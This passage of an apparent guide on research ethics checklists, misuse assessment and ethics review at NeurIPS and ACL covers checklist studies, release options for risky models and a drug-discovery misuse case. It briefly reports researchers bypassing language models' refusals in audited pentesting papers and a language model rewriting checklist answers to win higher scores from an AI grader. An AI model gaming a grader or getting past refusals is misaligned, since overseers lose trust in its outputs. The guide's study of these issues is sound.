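The 53% figure seems to combine authors who answered no with those who answered N/A. The researchers counted 223 noes to this question in the main track, about 12% of its 1,809 papers, so most of the 53% probably chose N/A. Some of these papers may rightly report no risk. A paper on parsing medieval Latin, for example, might have none to discuss. ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational and encourages authors to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. The study didn't assess which papers posed risks, so it can't show how many of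 the 53% should have answered yes.

The 53% could also understate the problem, because some authors who answered yes hadn't discussed risks either. Jinnath and Zhao found papers that supported a yes by citing a limitations section that covered only technical details, but they didn't count these cases systematically.

The researchers judged the justifications for "no" answers by length, classing 44.9% of the 2,074 in the main track as poor because they were empty or had about ten words or fewer. This test is crude, as the researchers acknowledge. It would reject "The creators published no licence and did not reply", which is a good explanation in nine words, but accept an evasive answer of 20 words. The 213 empty justifications are better evidence of carelessness, since authors should have explained every "no".

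Authors who hadn't discussed risks left the justification blank in 17.1% of cases, compared with 3.1% for authors who hadn't documented their use of AI assistants. A plausible explanation is that authors expected questions about their use of chatbots but not about risk.

Jinnath and Zhao counted a contradiction when authors answered no to a general question and yes to a more specific one that depended on it. For example, an author might report using no human annotators and then report that an ethics board had approved collecting data from annotators. The study's abstract gives the share of checklists with contradictions as 6%, but the body of the paper gives 15.5% for the main track and 18.1% for Findings. The main-track figure is probably the one to use, because it rests on a count of 281 papers out of 1,809.

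A reader can tell from these contradictions, without reading the paper, that at least one answer is wrong. They don't show dishonesty, because an author may have misread the general question and answered the specific ones correctly. The organisers could prevent most such errors by disabling questions that no longer apply, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

### Two earlier studies

Older research covers different forms and weaker AI models, but it includes data on rejected papers, which the published EMNLP checklists lack. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed anonymous checklists from 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. The 19 or so items were about reproducibility, such as whether a paper reported each model's parameter count, and not about ethics.

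Magnusson and colleagues compared checklist answers for accepted papers with the reporting in 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting rates were higher with the checklist for eight of ten items. Some of this increase may reflect overclaiming rather than real improvement, because researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures came from authors' own answers. Rates then changed little across the four conferences, which suggests that any benefit came early and levelled off.

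Papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates, except that papers with yes for every item fell below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors in this group ticked every box regardless of what their papers contained. They also infer that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklists, since answering yes to every item didn't help. Both inferences are reasonable, but the researchers couldn't confirm either because their data didn't include the papers themselves.

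They also cite a more direct test of accuracy from NeurIPS 2019, where authors reported that code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code, and some authors may have meant they would release it later. Even so, this was one of the easiest claims on the form to verify, and reviewers did not confirm over a quarter of the yes answers.

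The other study, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), tested whether AI could help authors complete the form. NeurIPS authors were offered an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant compared each answer with the text of the paper and suggested improvements, which only the authors saw. Volunteers made 234 submissions, and some submitted the same paper more than once.

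Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, a small and self-selected group, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. Of the 52 who listed problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness, the two most common complaints. In one case the assistant mistook a discussion of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, for evidence of human subjects.

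Authors' behaviour is better evidence here than their opinions. In 40 cases an author submitted the same paper to the assistant twice, and in 39 of these the author had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on broader impacts from N/A to yes. Goldberg and colleagues had no comparison group, so they don't claim that the assistant caused these changes. A longer justification also isn't necessarily more accurate. They showed that another language model could rewrite justifications to get higher scores from the assistant, with no change to the paper.

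The assistant was least reliable on the code of ethics question. On every other question, its scores varied less across repeated runs on the same paper than they did between papers. On the code question, they varied about as much across runs as between papers, so a score revealed little about the paper. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably be more consistent. But no model can check how much a team paid its annotators if the manuscript doesn't include that information.

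### The case for self-certification

Authors who fill in the checklist are certifying their own compliance. The main argument for this is that they know things reviewers don't, such as where the data came from and what they intend to release, and a well-timed question can prompt them to act on that knowledge. ACL Rolling Review describes its checklist as a point of reflection and urges authors to read it early, since it may affect how they do the research.

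There is modest evidence that prompting changes what authors write. Reporting seems to have improved after the ACL conferences introduced their reproducibility checklist, and authors expanded their justifications after using the NeurIPS assistant. None of these studies tested whether prompting changes the research itself. An author who first opens the form on the night of the deadline has time to add a paragraph on risks, but realistically not to retrain a model on different data.

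Magnusson and colleagues recommended that conferences publish the answers because self-reports are unreliable and publication would add accountability. Readers could also use the published answers as an index to the paper. The EMNLP results suggest that publication alone doesn't ensure careful answers, since Jinnath and Zhao believe the authors knew their answers would be public. But nobody compared them with similar authors whose answers stayed private, so publication may still have helped.

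A conference can also hold an author to a declaration. Suppose a team states that it confirmed its face dataset was still available, and a reader later shows that the creators had withdrawn it two years earlier. The team has made a false statement, which is easier to prove than a failure to think about discrimination. This depends on authors being specific. If the team had written only that its work conformed to the code, it could reply that it had misunderstood the clause or hadn't known of the withdrawal. None of the studies tested whether the prospect of exposure makes authors more honest.

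### The case against it

In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue that the "long and tedious" NeurIPS checklist leads researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy. They also complain that the checklist doesn't reach readers. NeurIPS now publishes the final version with each paper, but after the references and any appendices, where few people are likely to look.

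Barnett and colleagues' survey suggests that a different format wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, offered authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024. Only 37 of 133 papers used it, and six of those only reported IRB approval. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires a statement. Of its 50 papers on AI in 2024 and 2025, 49 included one, but many kept to the topics in the instructions, such as funding and informed consent. The two conferences attract different work, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that nearly everyone writes something when a statement is required, and that the instructions largely determine what they write about.

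Authors also have little incentive to volunteer a problem. They want their papers accepted, and a yes on the code question attracts less attention than a no. NeurIPS tries to offset this by tolerating noes and by instructing reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Some authors do disclose problems. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers no on broader impacts and admits that it covers only a benefit. Li and colleagues also answer no, but their answer is more informative than many yes answers because it lists several risks that their paper doesn't discuss in comparable detail, including unsafe changes to models and unequal effects on users.

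An author may find that kind of candour easier on broader impacts than on the code, because leaving out a discussion of harms makes a paper incomplete, while breaching the code is misconduct. Both of these papers answer yes on the code, each with a single sentence that affirms compliance without details.

The lack of verification is the most serious objection, and the NeurIPS 2019 figures on code are the best evidence for it. None of these studies reports a comparable figure for the ethics questions. Ethical claims could be less accurate than claims about code, because they are harder to check and more embarrassing to get wrong, but most machine-learning papers probably comply with the code of ethics, so even a careless yes will often be true. The EMNLP study can't settle this, because it measured the length and consistency of authors' answers, not their accuracy.

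Jinnath and Zhao recommend banning empty justifications and setting a minimum length. The ban is sensible, but a minimum length would mostly lead authors to pad their answers. NeurIPS would gain more by requiring authors to state, under the code question, which datasets they used, when they confirmed that each was still available, and what they will release. A theorist could answer "none" to all three.

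Specific answers would also make audits practical. Magnusson and colleagues advise conferences to combine self-reports with manual checks of the papers. NeurIPS could take a random sample of a few hundred accepted papers, look up every dataset they name, and publish the share of "yes" answers that were wrong. This audit would cover only the clauses on data and would need people with time to do it, but it would give the conference its first estimate of how far it can trust the declaration.

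## Assessing misuse and choosing how to release the work

An audit of the datasets that papers name could expose false statements about data, but it couldn't show whether a team was right to release a model. For the team that fine-tuned a public language model on political fundraising emails, release is the hardest part of the declaration. The model writes more persuasive appeals, which would also help someone running a fake campaign. Under the NeurIPS code, models with "a high risk for misuse or dual-use" need safeguards, but the code doesn't define high risk or give authors a way to estimate it.

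### Foundational work and direct paths to harm

Authors can start with the checklist's distinction between foundational work and work with a direct path to harm. The organisers' contrast between a generic training algorithm and a better image generator suggests a rough test, which is whether the paper supplies a specific capability that a misuser lacks. A faster training algorithm helps everyone who trains models about equally. The fundraising model could write persuasive emails for a fraudster who writes clumsy ones, without further research.

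A paper can contain both kinds of work. Suppose a team invents a cheaper way to fine-tune any language model and demonstrates it by imitating the writing of named politicians. The method is foundational, but the demonstration shows how to use it for impersonation, so the team should discuss that risk.

NeurIPS also wants authors to consider harms other than misuse. These can arise when a system works as intended, or when people use it as intended but it gives wrong results. The fundraising model could press lonely pensioners to give more than they can afford, and the campaign would count that as a success. It could also invent a claim about an opponent that the campaign sends out without checking. Safeguards against fraudsters wouldn't prevent either harm.

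### Five things to write down

If the path to misuse looks direct, authors can assess it by writing down who would misuse the work, what harmful act they would commit, how much the paper would add to their existing abilities, which safeguard would reduce that added ability, and what drawbacks the safeguard would have. NeurIPS doesn't prescribe this procedure, but a paragraph covering all five points would answer most of the checklist's questions about misuse and safeguards.

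"Malicious actors" is too vague a description of the misuser, because potential misusers differ in what they can already do. An intelligence service can train its own model, so the fundraising team's release would hardly matter to it, but a small-time fraudster might gain a lot. The harmful act should also be specific enough to count in principle, such as sending emails that impersonate a real campaign and direct donations to the sender's account, rather than "disinformation".

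To judge what a paper adds, authors should compare what would happen if they published it with what would happen if they didn't. Even if they don't publish, existing public models and papers will still be available, as will whatever other teams are about to publish. Authors can easily overestimate the paper's effect by blaming it for all the harm its technology does, or underestimate it by assuming that it adds nothing because something similar exists.

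The safeguard has to work against the person the authors expect to misuse the work. Removing donors' names from the training emails protects the donors, but it doesn't hinder a fraudster. Requiring people to apply for access might, though the team would have to review the applications and some honest campaigns would never apply.

Authors have more options if they do all this early. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) argues for "upstream" reviews of the risks and benefits of biological AI models, because a model that helps design treatments can also have harmful uses. Before training anything, the fundraising team could have chosen to use the same emails to build a detector of fraudulent appeals, but once it has trained the persuasive model, it can only decide what to release.

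### A worked estimate

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

*added expected harm = attempts × (success rate with the paper − success rate without it) × harm per success*

Suppose fraudsters email a million fake appeals a year. With the public models they already have, 0.10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200. With the team's model, 0.12% would succeed, so the release would raise the number of victims from 1,000 to 1,200 and add $40,000 in losses. Someone who blamed the team for all the fraud committed with its model would attribute $240,000 in losses to the release, while someone who argued that the original model was already public would attribute none.

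The table varies these invented numbers.

| Scenario | Attempts without the release | Attempts with it | Success rate without | Success rate with | Added losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good public model already exists | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | $40,000 |
| No comparable public model exists | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.12% | $140,000 |
| A good public model exists, but the release attracts new fraudsters | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | $160,000 |

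In the last row, the original million attempts still add $40,000. The extra 500,000 attempts would not have happened without the release, so their success rate without it is zero, and they add another $120,000.

Building on a public model therefore has two opposite effects on the risk of misuse. The paper adds less to the risk because misusers already had most of the capability. But more people can repeat the work, since anyone can download the same model and follow the paper's instructions. Instructions for fine-tuning a company's private model would be of little use to outsiders. Chemistry has changed similarly, and *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* describes machine learning there as open to anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge. The argument that "the model was already public" accounts only for the first effect.

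A real team would have to use ranges because it wouldn't know any of these numbers precisely. The difference in success rates matters most and is hard to measure. Sending fraudulent test emails to unsuspecting people would be human-subjects research, and a review board might well refuse it. The team could instead ask paid raters to compare the new model's emails with the old one's. If the raters saw little difference, the added risk would probably be small, but the team would also have little to report. Authors who claim a large improvement in their results but a negligible benefit to misusers should explain how both can be true.

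The formula also omits benefits and adds up losses without regard to who bears them. It still shows which assumption a disagreement depends on. In this example, the team should worry more about attracting new fraudsters than about making existing ones slightly more effective.

### Impact statements in 2020 and 2021

The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 are a good record of how authors assess misuse without a set method. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed all 1,898 statements in that year's published papers. In about 10% of the papers, authors effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement didn't apply. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, roughly as expected if authors were distinguishing foundational work from work closer to use.

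The average statement had 169 words, enough to name a misuser and a harmful act but hardly enough to estimate what the paper added. The longest, for OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, had 4,337 words and discussed potential misuse in detail. The GPT-3 team included people whose main contribution was this kind of analysis, but most teams had no such help. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and 16% had sought outside support.

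For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the same statements. Some authors argued that their work made little difference to misusers. One team wrote that its method improved existing capabilities but "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning", and was therefore unlikely to facilitate misuse. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the improvement would bring in people who couldn't use the older methods.

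Authors usually counted wider access as a benefit. In 17 of the 300 statements, they described their work as democratising a technology by making it available to more people. One exception was a team working on image generation, which acknowledged that easier access could also "lower the technical entry barrier to misusers". Both views can be right, since people without technical skill could use a more accessible tool for fraud as well as for legitimate work.

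Few authors proposed a safeguard, even after NeurIPS shifted its emphasis to negative impacts in 2021. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found statements in about a third of that year's papers and studied a random sample of 231. Of these, 14% mentioned malicious users, 11% proposed a way to mitigate some harm, and 2.2% (five papers) had carried one out. One of the five had reduced its method's energy use, which does not address misuse.

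Many authors left the problem to practitioners, future research or their whole subfield. Those who left it to the subfield argued that their paper had the same risks as every other paper on the topic. Ethics reviewers disagreed about this. One thought the potential misuse of an image generator was no reason to reject a paper, partly because the concern wasn't unique to that technique. Another wrote that a different image-generation paper, by advancing the state of the art, "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem". The second reviewer's reasoning is closer to the formula. Each paper can add to a risk that the whole field shares, and if everyone disclaims responsibility for their own addition, no one will account for the total risk.

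Both years' statements come from published papers, so they may be better than those in the average submission. They are also several years old, and authors now have a code and a longer checklist to guide them.

### What authors wrote in 2026

Some recent checklist answers assess what a release adds. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) studies how to predict the performance of large models from small ones. Its authors justify answering yes to the Code of Ethics question by citing public data, open licences and the absence of human subjects, and also note that the models they release have at most 76.5 million parameters. The small size is a good reason, because people can already download far more capable models. The authors claim "no dual-use risk" in this answer but call the risk "negligible" in the next, which is easier to defend. They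 also mention a marginal risk of speeding up AI development, which is more than the checklist's guidance on foundational work requires.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) tests, among other things, whether language models can persuade one another to accept wrong answers. The authors used public questions and collected no data from people, but they warn that readers could treat one of their scores as a ranking of the models that are easiest to mislead. They could have completed the assessment by considering who would want such a ranking. A fraudster might use it to choose which company's chatbot to attack, although testing a few chatbots directly would perhaps work just as well.

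An argument that a paper adds little to the risk of misuse is more convincing when readers can check it. *Risks of AI scientists*, an article about the dangers of AI systems that carry out research, argues that people could already have identified the vulnerabilities it describes from existing knowledge, and that no specific exploits were developed or tested. Readers can confirm that the article contains no exploit, but they would need to know the field well to judge how obvious the vulnerabilities were.

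### Papers on AI agents that attack computers

The risk of misuse is much more direct in research on AI agents for penetration testing, where someone tries to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. Happe and Cito point out that anyone who obtains such an agent can use it against a system whose owner hasn't given permission. Only 15% of the 54 papers in their audit reported a concrete measure against misuse. The audit also covers how researchers protected their experiments and released their work.

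Authors paid most attention to safety inside the laboratory. In 91% of the papers, they described some protection for the experiment, such as isolating the agent or having a person approve its commands. These measures can prevent accidents like those in the 2026 cybersecurity tests, but they don't restrain someone who downloads the agent and runs it elsewhere.

| What the paper reports about release | Papers |
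|---|---|
| Source code published | 21 (39%) |
| Attack prompts published, but not the full code | 6 (11%) |
| Code withheld or access restricted for security reasons | 4 (7%) |
| Nothing | 23 (43%) |

Authors who released code or prompts were more likely to acknowledge dual use (70%) than those who didn't (44%). Recognising a danger evidently doesn't make authors withhold their work, although some may have discussed the danger because they had already decided to publish. Many had a reason to publish, since the benefit they cited most often was easing the shortage of human testers or making security testing more widely available.

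Only two papers noted that better language models would make the agent more dangerous. This omission is important because users can often replace the model inside an agent with a newer one. The success rate in the formula then rises without further work by the authors, so an estimate made at publication may soon be too low.

The 15% figure for concrete measures depends on a strict definition. Happe and Cito counted withheld code only if the authors gave security as the reason, and they excluded generic advice to defenders. When they counted both generic advice and unexplained withholding, the share of papers with some countermeasure rose to 70%. That figure is probably too high, since researchers often withhold code for commercial reasons or because they never tidied it up. The audit also covers only what papers report, and some authors may have taken precautions they didn't mention.

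### The drug-discovery study

A 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues shows how serious misuse can be in a project with no human subjects. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, to speak about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. To prepare, the company redirected its software from finding medicines to finding toxic substances. Within hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules, including a known nerve agent, though nobody made any of them.

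The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". They added that machine-learning research didn't require people to consider misuse. NeurIPS had in fact required impact statements in 2020, but researchers at a company that publishes in chemistry journals would have had little reason to know that.

This project had no human participants for an IRB to protect. The company's ordinary research could also have passed most of the data checks, because the danger came from a new use of a legitimate tool. The question about who might misuse the work was the most likely to have revealed that danger.

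The study is weaker evidence about weapons than some headlines suggested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that the study showed how easily someone could redirect the tool, but that nobody tested whether the proposed molecules were toxic. Anyone misusing the tool would still have to make a substance and use it. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This is a strong argument that the software adds little for an experienced state programme. It is less reassuring about people who lack expertise, though they would also struggle most with the practical steps.

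The formula helps little here. Suppose 20 groups attempt such an attack over a decade, the software raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths, or 0.2 if the increase is a hundredth as large. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these numbers, so a cautious author would put more weight on how severe and irreversible the harm would be, and would withhold anything that readers don't need.

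Urbina and colleagues did roughly that. They published a warning without the operational detail, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they briefed the White House science office. Their recommendations included a hotline for reporting suspicious work and a controlled interface through which outsiders could query models, with code and data available on request. Hendrix's *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* reports that they also called for an industry code of conduct under which companies would train employees and secure their technology. Publishing the warning carried some risk because it told potential misusers that the idea might work. But the researchers thought of the idea as soon as someone asked them the question, so others could probably have done the same. NeurIPS now lists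 the paper as further reading on dual use.

### Release options

Authors who have assessed the risk can choose among several ways of releasing the work, and can combine them.

| Choice | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nobody, once people have copies | Misusers get the same access as everyone else, and the authors can't recall it |
| Delay | The authors, until they publish | Nobody uses the time to prepare, or another team publishes first |
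| Gated access | Whoever hosts the work and approves users | An approved user shares a copy, or outsiders rebuild the work from the paper |
| Use-restricting licence | The rights holder, usually through a court or a hosting site | Misusers ignore it or stay anonymous, and people who adapt the work drop the terms |
| Withheld parts | The authors and anyone else who has them | Others reconstruct the missing parts, or defenders can't get them |
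| Disclosure to affected vendors | The authors can report a flaw, but only the vendor can fix its product | The vendor ignores the report or can't update copies that people already have |

Full release is the right choice for most machine-learning work. It lets other researchers find errors, and it has little downside when the added harm is close to zero, as with the small models in the scaling study. Because full release can't be undone, authors who are unsure can start with a more restricted release and loosen the restrictions later.

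Delaying release is useful only if someone uses the time, for example to fix a flaw or build a detector. Authors also have to plan the delay around the conference. ICLR makes every submission public, so the delay would have to end before they submit there.

The two forms of gated access give a team very different amounts of control. If the team hosts its model and lets people query it, the team can monitor use and cut off anyone who appears to be committing fraud. If it lets approved people download the model, its control largely ends with the download. A single approved user could then upload the model to a file-sharing site, as someone did with Microsoft's withdrawn dataset of celebrity faces.

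The code's example of a safeguard is requiring users to agree to a code of conduct before they get access. A fraudster can agree and then break the rules, so this does little unless someone also checks who the users are or what they do. Safety filters, another safeguard in the checklist, can block some harmful requests, but people who have a copy of the model can often remove them.

Many agents rely on a language model hosted by a company, which may be able to limit misuse even after researchers publish the agent's code. Happe and Cito suggest that such companies could screen requests and restrict access to dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that this raises questions of fairness, because the companies would decide which security researchers get access. Such safeguards are also unreliable. In nine of the papers Happe and Cito audited, the researchers had bypassed a model's refusals,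 and in three others they had picked a model with weaker ones.

*Licences.* Under the NeurIPS code, authors who release data or models should provide a licence that includes the intended uses and limitations. Such a licence can deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and can give a hosting site grounds to remove a copy. But it won't deter someone who is already committing a crime, and a university is unlikely to sue an anonymous fraudster abroad. Restrictions also get lost as people adapt the work, as happened in most repositories offering models trained on Microsoft's face dataset. Authors should put any restriction in the licence itself, because a warning elsewhere may not bind anyone.

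Withholding part of the work is most effective when that part is hard to reconstruct, and code often isn't. Riehl and colleagues cite several AI systems that generate working software from the text of a paper, so leaving out the code but describing the method fully may provide very little protection. Data can be harder to replace, which is a reason to censor the most dangerous parts of a chemical dataset before release.

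Withholding information can also backfire. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of a known toxin published their findings without its genetic sequence, so that nobody could use the sequence to produce it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* presents this as an attempt to act responsibly that may have increased the risk. An obvious omission can draw attention to a result, and it prevents people who might develop a defence from studying the missing part. Authors can reduce the second problem by sharing that part with defenders in confidence.

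Of these options, only disclosure to the vendor can remove the weakness itself. Under the NeurIPS code, authors who expose a security flaw should make that disclosure. In Happe and Cito's audit, the one paper that found a new conventional vulnerability reported it to the vendor. In nine papers, researchers had bypassed a model's refusals, but none of these papers mentioned telling the model's provider, perhaps because the researchers saw the bypass as a routine step rather than a finding. Happe and Cito recommend that researchers report bypasses too, and give providers time to respond. This works best for hosted models. If people have downloaded the model, the provider can improve the next version but can't repair the copies already in use.

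In the scenario where the fundraising team's full release attracts new fraudsters, it adds $160,000 a year in losses. If the team instead hosts the model for approved researchers, and the people responsible for half of the existing million attempts can rebuild it from the paper, their success rate rises by the same 0.02 percentage points and the added losses are $20,000. On these invented numbers, restricting access prevents most of the harm because it keeps newcomers out, even though determined misusers can get around it. However, staff must check applications and run the server, and some small honest campaigns go without the model. If those campaigns could easily use an existing public model instead, restricting access is probably worthwhile.

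### Safeguards, access and reproducibility

A team that restricts its model follows the code's clause on responsible release but may seem to breach two others. Under the access clause, it is "important" for authors who release research artifacts to provide the information outsiders need to scrutinise them, such as code and model weights. Under the reproducibility clause, every submission should come with enough information for others to reproduce its results.

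The access and reproducibility clauses are more compatible than they look. The access clause applies only to what authors release. Under the reproducibility clause, the information authors provide "can include" code, data and weights, and NeurIPS added descriptions of the code to that list in the 2026 handbook. The checklist lets authors limit access to a model, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Authors can also answer no to the question about open code. NeurIPS won't reject a paper just for leaving out its code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

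Authors may submit code and data with a paper, and reviewers must keep them confidential and use them only for the review. This lets a team support its claims before publication without giving the material to everyone. It is only a partial solution, because NeurIPS also says that authors should provide links for the wider community once a paper is accepted, and few reviewers have time to rerun a large experiment.

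The two clauses do conflict when the result is itself a harmful capability, because instructions that let an honest researcher reproduce an attack also let an attacker carry it out. The code gives neither clause priority, so authors have to decide, and they should start from the claims they want readers to believe. For each claim, they can work out the least information someone would need to check it, publish that, and restrict the rest.

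The fundraising team's main claim is that its model is more persuasive than the original. Another researcher can test this by sending the same requests to both models and asking raters to compare the emails. This requires access to the hosted model but not a copy of the weights. The team can publish its general method and results, and give the exact training settings to approved researchers. A security team could publish how often its attack succeeded and what kind of flaw it exploited, and hold back the working program until the vendor fixes the flaw.

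Sometimes authors can't support a claim without information that is too dangerous to share even with a small group of approved researchers. Since readers of a conference paper couldn't check such a claim, the authors should drop it or take the finding to people who can act on it, such as the vendor or a government agency.

Authors who restrict access should explain the arrangement in the paper, as the NeurIPS handbook advises for datasets. "Available on request" is too vague, because readers can't tell who will decide, on what grounds or how long the restriction will last. Requests can also go unanswered after the student who handled them graduates. The fundraising team could name the university office that approves applications, list the criteria, give a date for reconsidering the restriction and promise a reply within a month, which an outsider could test by applying.

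## Flagging and reviewing a paper

When the team behind the fundraising model submits its paper to NeurIPS, several ordinary reviewers will read it, but an ethics specialist probably won't unless someone flags it. In 2021 reviewers flagged about one paper in 34, so ethics review depends heavily on whether they flag the right ones.

### From flag to decision at NeurIPS in 2026

Suppose a reviewer worries that fraudsters could use the model to impersonate real campaigns. The reviewer would tick "Deception and harassment", one of eight boxes on the 2026 NeurIPS review form for major concerns that need a specialist. Reviewers with no concern, or only a very minor one, tick a different box. Those who see a clear breach explain it in their review and needn't consult anyone. The area chair can also flag the paper, and is responsible for making sure that questionable papers are flagged.

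According to the form, a flag means that the concerns "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated", which is a fairly high bar. Reviewers shouldn't lower a paper's score before the ethics review, so a suspicion doesn't count against the authors until someone has checked it. But this works only if reviewers revisit their scores afterwards. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised scores just to end an exchange with the authors and were then silent or critical in private. Reviewers that tired might not revisit their scores in response to an ethics comment.

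The form links to the Code of Ethics for guidance on when to flag a paper. In the code, NeurIPS sets out what authors should do, but not how serious a doubt should be before a reviewer flags it. Authors should say whether their work could facilitate fraud, and the fundraising team has done so. The reviewer must judge alone whether the remaining risk is major.

NeurIPS (2026) scheduled ordinary reviewing from 29 May to 25 June for both its main track and its dataset track. The main ethics review period followed from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August for late requests. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers.

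NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* describe the ethics reviewer's job in more detail than the 2026 call does. Reviewers should check whether each flagged concern is real, look for concerns that nobody flagged, judge whether the authors' safeguards are sufficient, and suggest others where appropriate. A paper doesn't have to remove a risk completely, and reviewers may conclude that there is no ethical concern. For the fundraising paper, they would consider whether the model makes impersonation easier and whether the application process would stop a fraudster.

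Ethics reviewers have to assess a paper without knowing who wrote it or seeing the project's records. In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS told reviewers to rely on what authors disclose in the paper, the supplementary material, any datasheets and the checklist. An ethics reviewer who notices that a team hasn't explained how it paid its annotators therefore can't find out whether it underpaid them.

The 2023 guidelines also suggest that authors replace a harmful application if it is incidental to the paper's contribution. In an example that NeurIPS calls extreme, a paper would demonstrate its method by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. If the application and the contribution are inseparable, as in reconstructing a face from a recording of someone's speech, reviewers should weigh the scientific merits against the potential harm. The fundraising model is closer to the second case,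 because persuasion is its whole purpose.

Authors see the ethics reviews without the reviewers' names during the response period. They can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters but can't upload a revised paper, so at this stage they can only explain themselves or promise changes. The fundraising team might promise to publish its criteria for granting access. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair then continue the discussion where the authors can't see it. Ethics reviewers only advise, and the program committee decides whether to reject a paper.

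The conference publishes the ordinary reviews of an accepted paper and the discussion with the authors, but it publishes the ethics review only if the authors agree. Reviews of a rejected paper stay private unless the authors release them. Readers of the published fundraising paper may therefore never learn that a specialist objected to it.

One reason for this discretion is that a flag is only a suspicion, and making it public could damage a student's reputation before anyone has checked it. Luccioni and colleagues saw a clear educational benefit in publishing ethics reviews, but thought doing so could draw unhelpful public attention to the process. However, this discretion also prevents outsiders from examining how the conference handles most concerns. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected as well as accepted papers, including the ethics flags, so researchers can study them.

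### Flags that don't need a specialist

ACL Rolling Review has published the most practical advice on when not to flag a paper. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) lists patterns that led to false flags in earlier rounds. The most common was a flag without a reason. Reviewers were supposed to justify each flag, but in a "huge majority" of cases they left the field blank or wrote something like "None" or "No ethical concerns".

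Another common mistake was to flag a paper because it lacked an ethics section, which ACL doesn't require, or because the authors had filled in the checklist badly. Reviewers should report a bad checklist to the action editor, who has much the same role as an area chair. Problems with copyright, consent or transparency also don't justify a full ethics review by themselves. A reviewer who finds that a paper breaks a dataset's licence can tell the authors directly, and needs a specialist only if the problem needs a closer look.

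Alikhani and Prabhakaran also warn against flagging by topic. A paper doesn't need ethics review merely because it uses data or human annotators, covers a sensitive subject such as misinformation, has a medical or legal application, or is itself about ethics. Reviewers should look for a specific problem, such as annotators reading traumatic material without adequate safeguards.

At ACL conferences, ethics chairs screen the flags before assigning reviewers. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record that reviewers and editors flagged 391 papers for the 2024 conference, and that the chairs judged 75 of them to need a full review. Authors withdrew some papers and the organisers desk-rejected others. The report gives 56 final assessments: one paper had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues, and the committee recommended rejecting four.

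Screening saved specialists from reading several hundred papers, and nearly all of the papers they did assess had some problem. But the chairs made the first selection quickly, and a chair also took part in each final assessment, so the two stages weren't independent. Under ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a flag with the justification "None" counts as false and doesn't need a response, so the chairs could easily miss a real concern that a reviewer didn't write down.

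### When the norms are the problem

ACL Rolling Review counts an ethical issue as substantial only if the risk of harm is "outside the current norms" of the field, which works badly when the usual practice is harmful. Suppose most papers on online forums quote users word for word without asking them, and a reviewer objects because anyone could search for a quote and identify its writer. The reviewer can connect the objection to the privacy section of ACL's code, as the guidelines require. But the risk is no greater than in other papers on forums, so on a strict reading the issue isn't substantial, and if the conference accepts the paper, it becomes another precedent for the practice.

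Without the standard, an author could lose a publication for doing what hundreds of others did, only because the paper reached a stricter reviewer. Authors also need to know the rules before they collect their data. The guidelines acknowledge that norms evolve, but they don't explain who decides when a norm has changed or how a reviewer would know.

Norms are also a poor guide when the field is divided. In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers debated whether researchers could train models on data downloaded from public repositories, and how far to enforce copyright. A reviewer who consulted current norms could have found support for either side.

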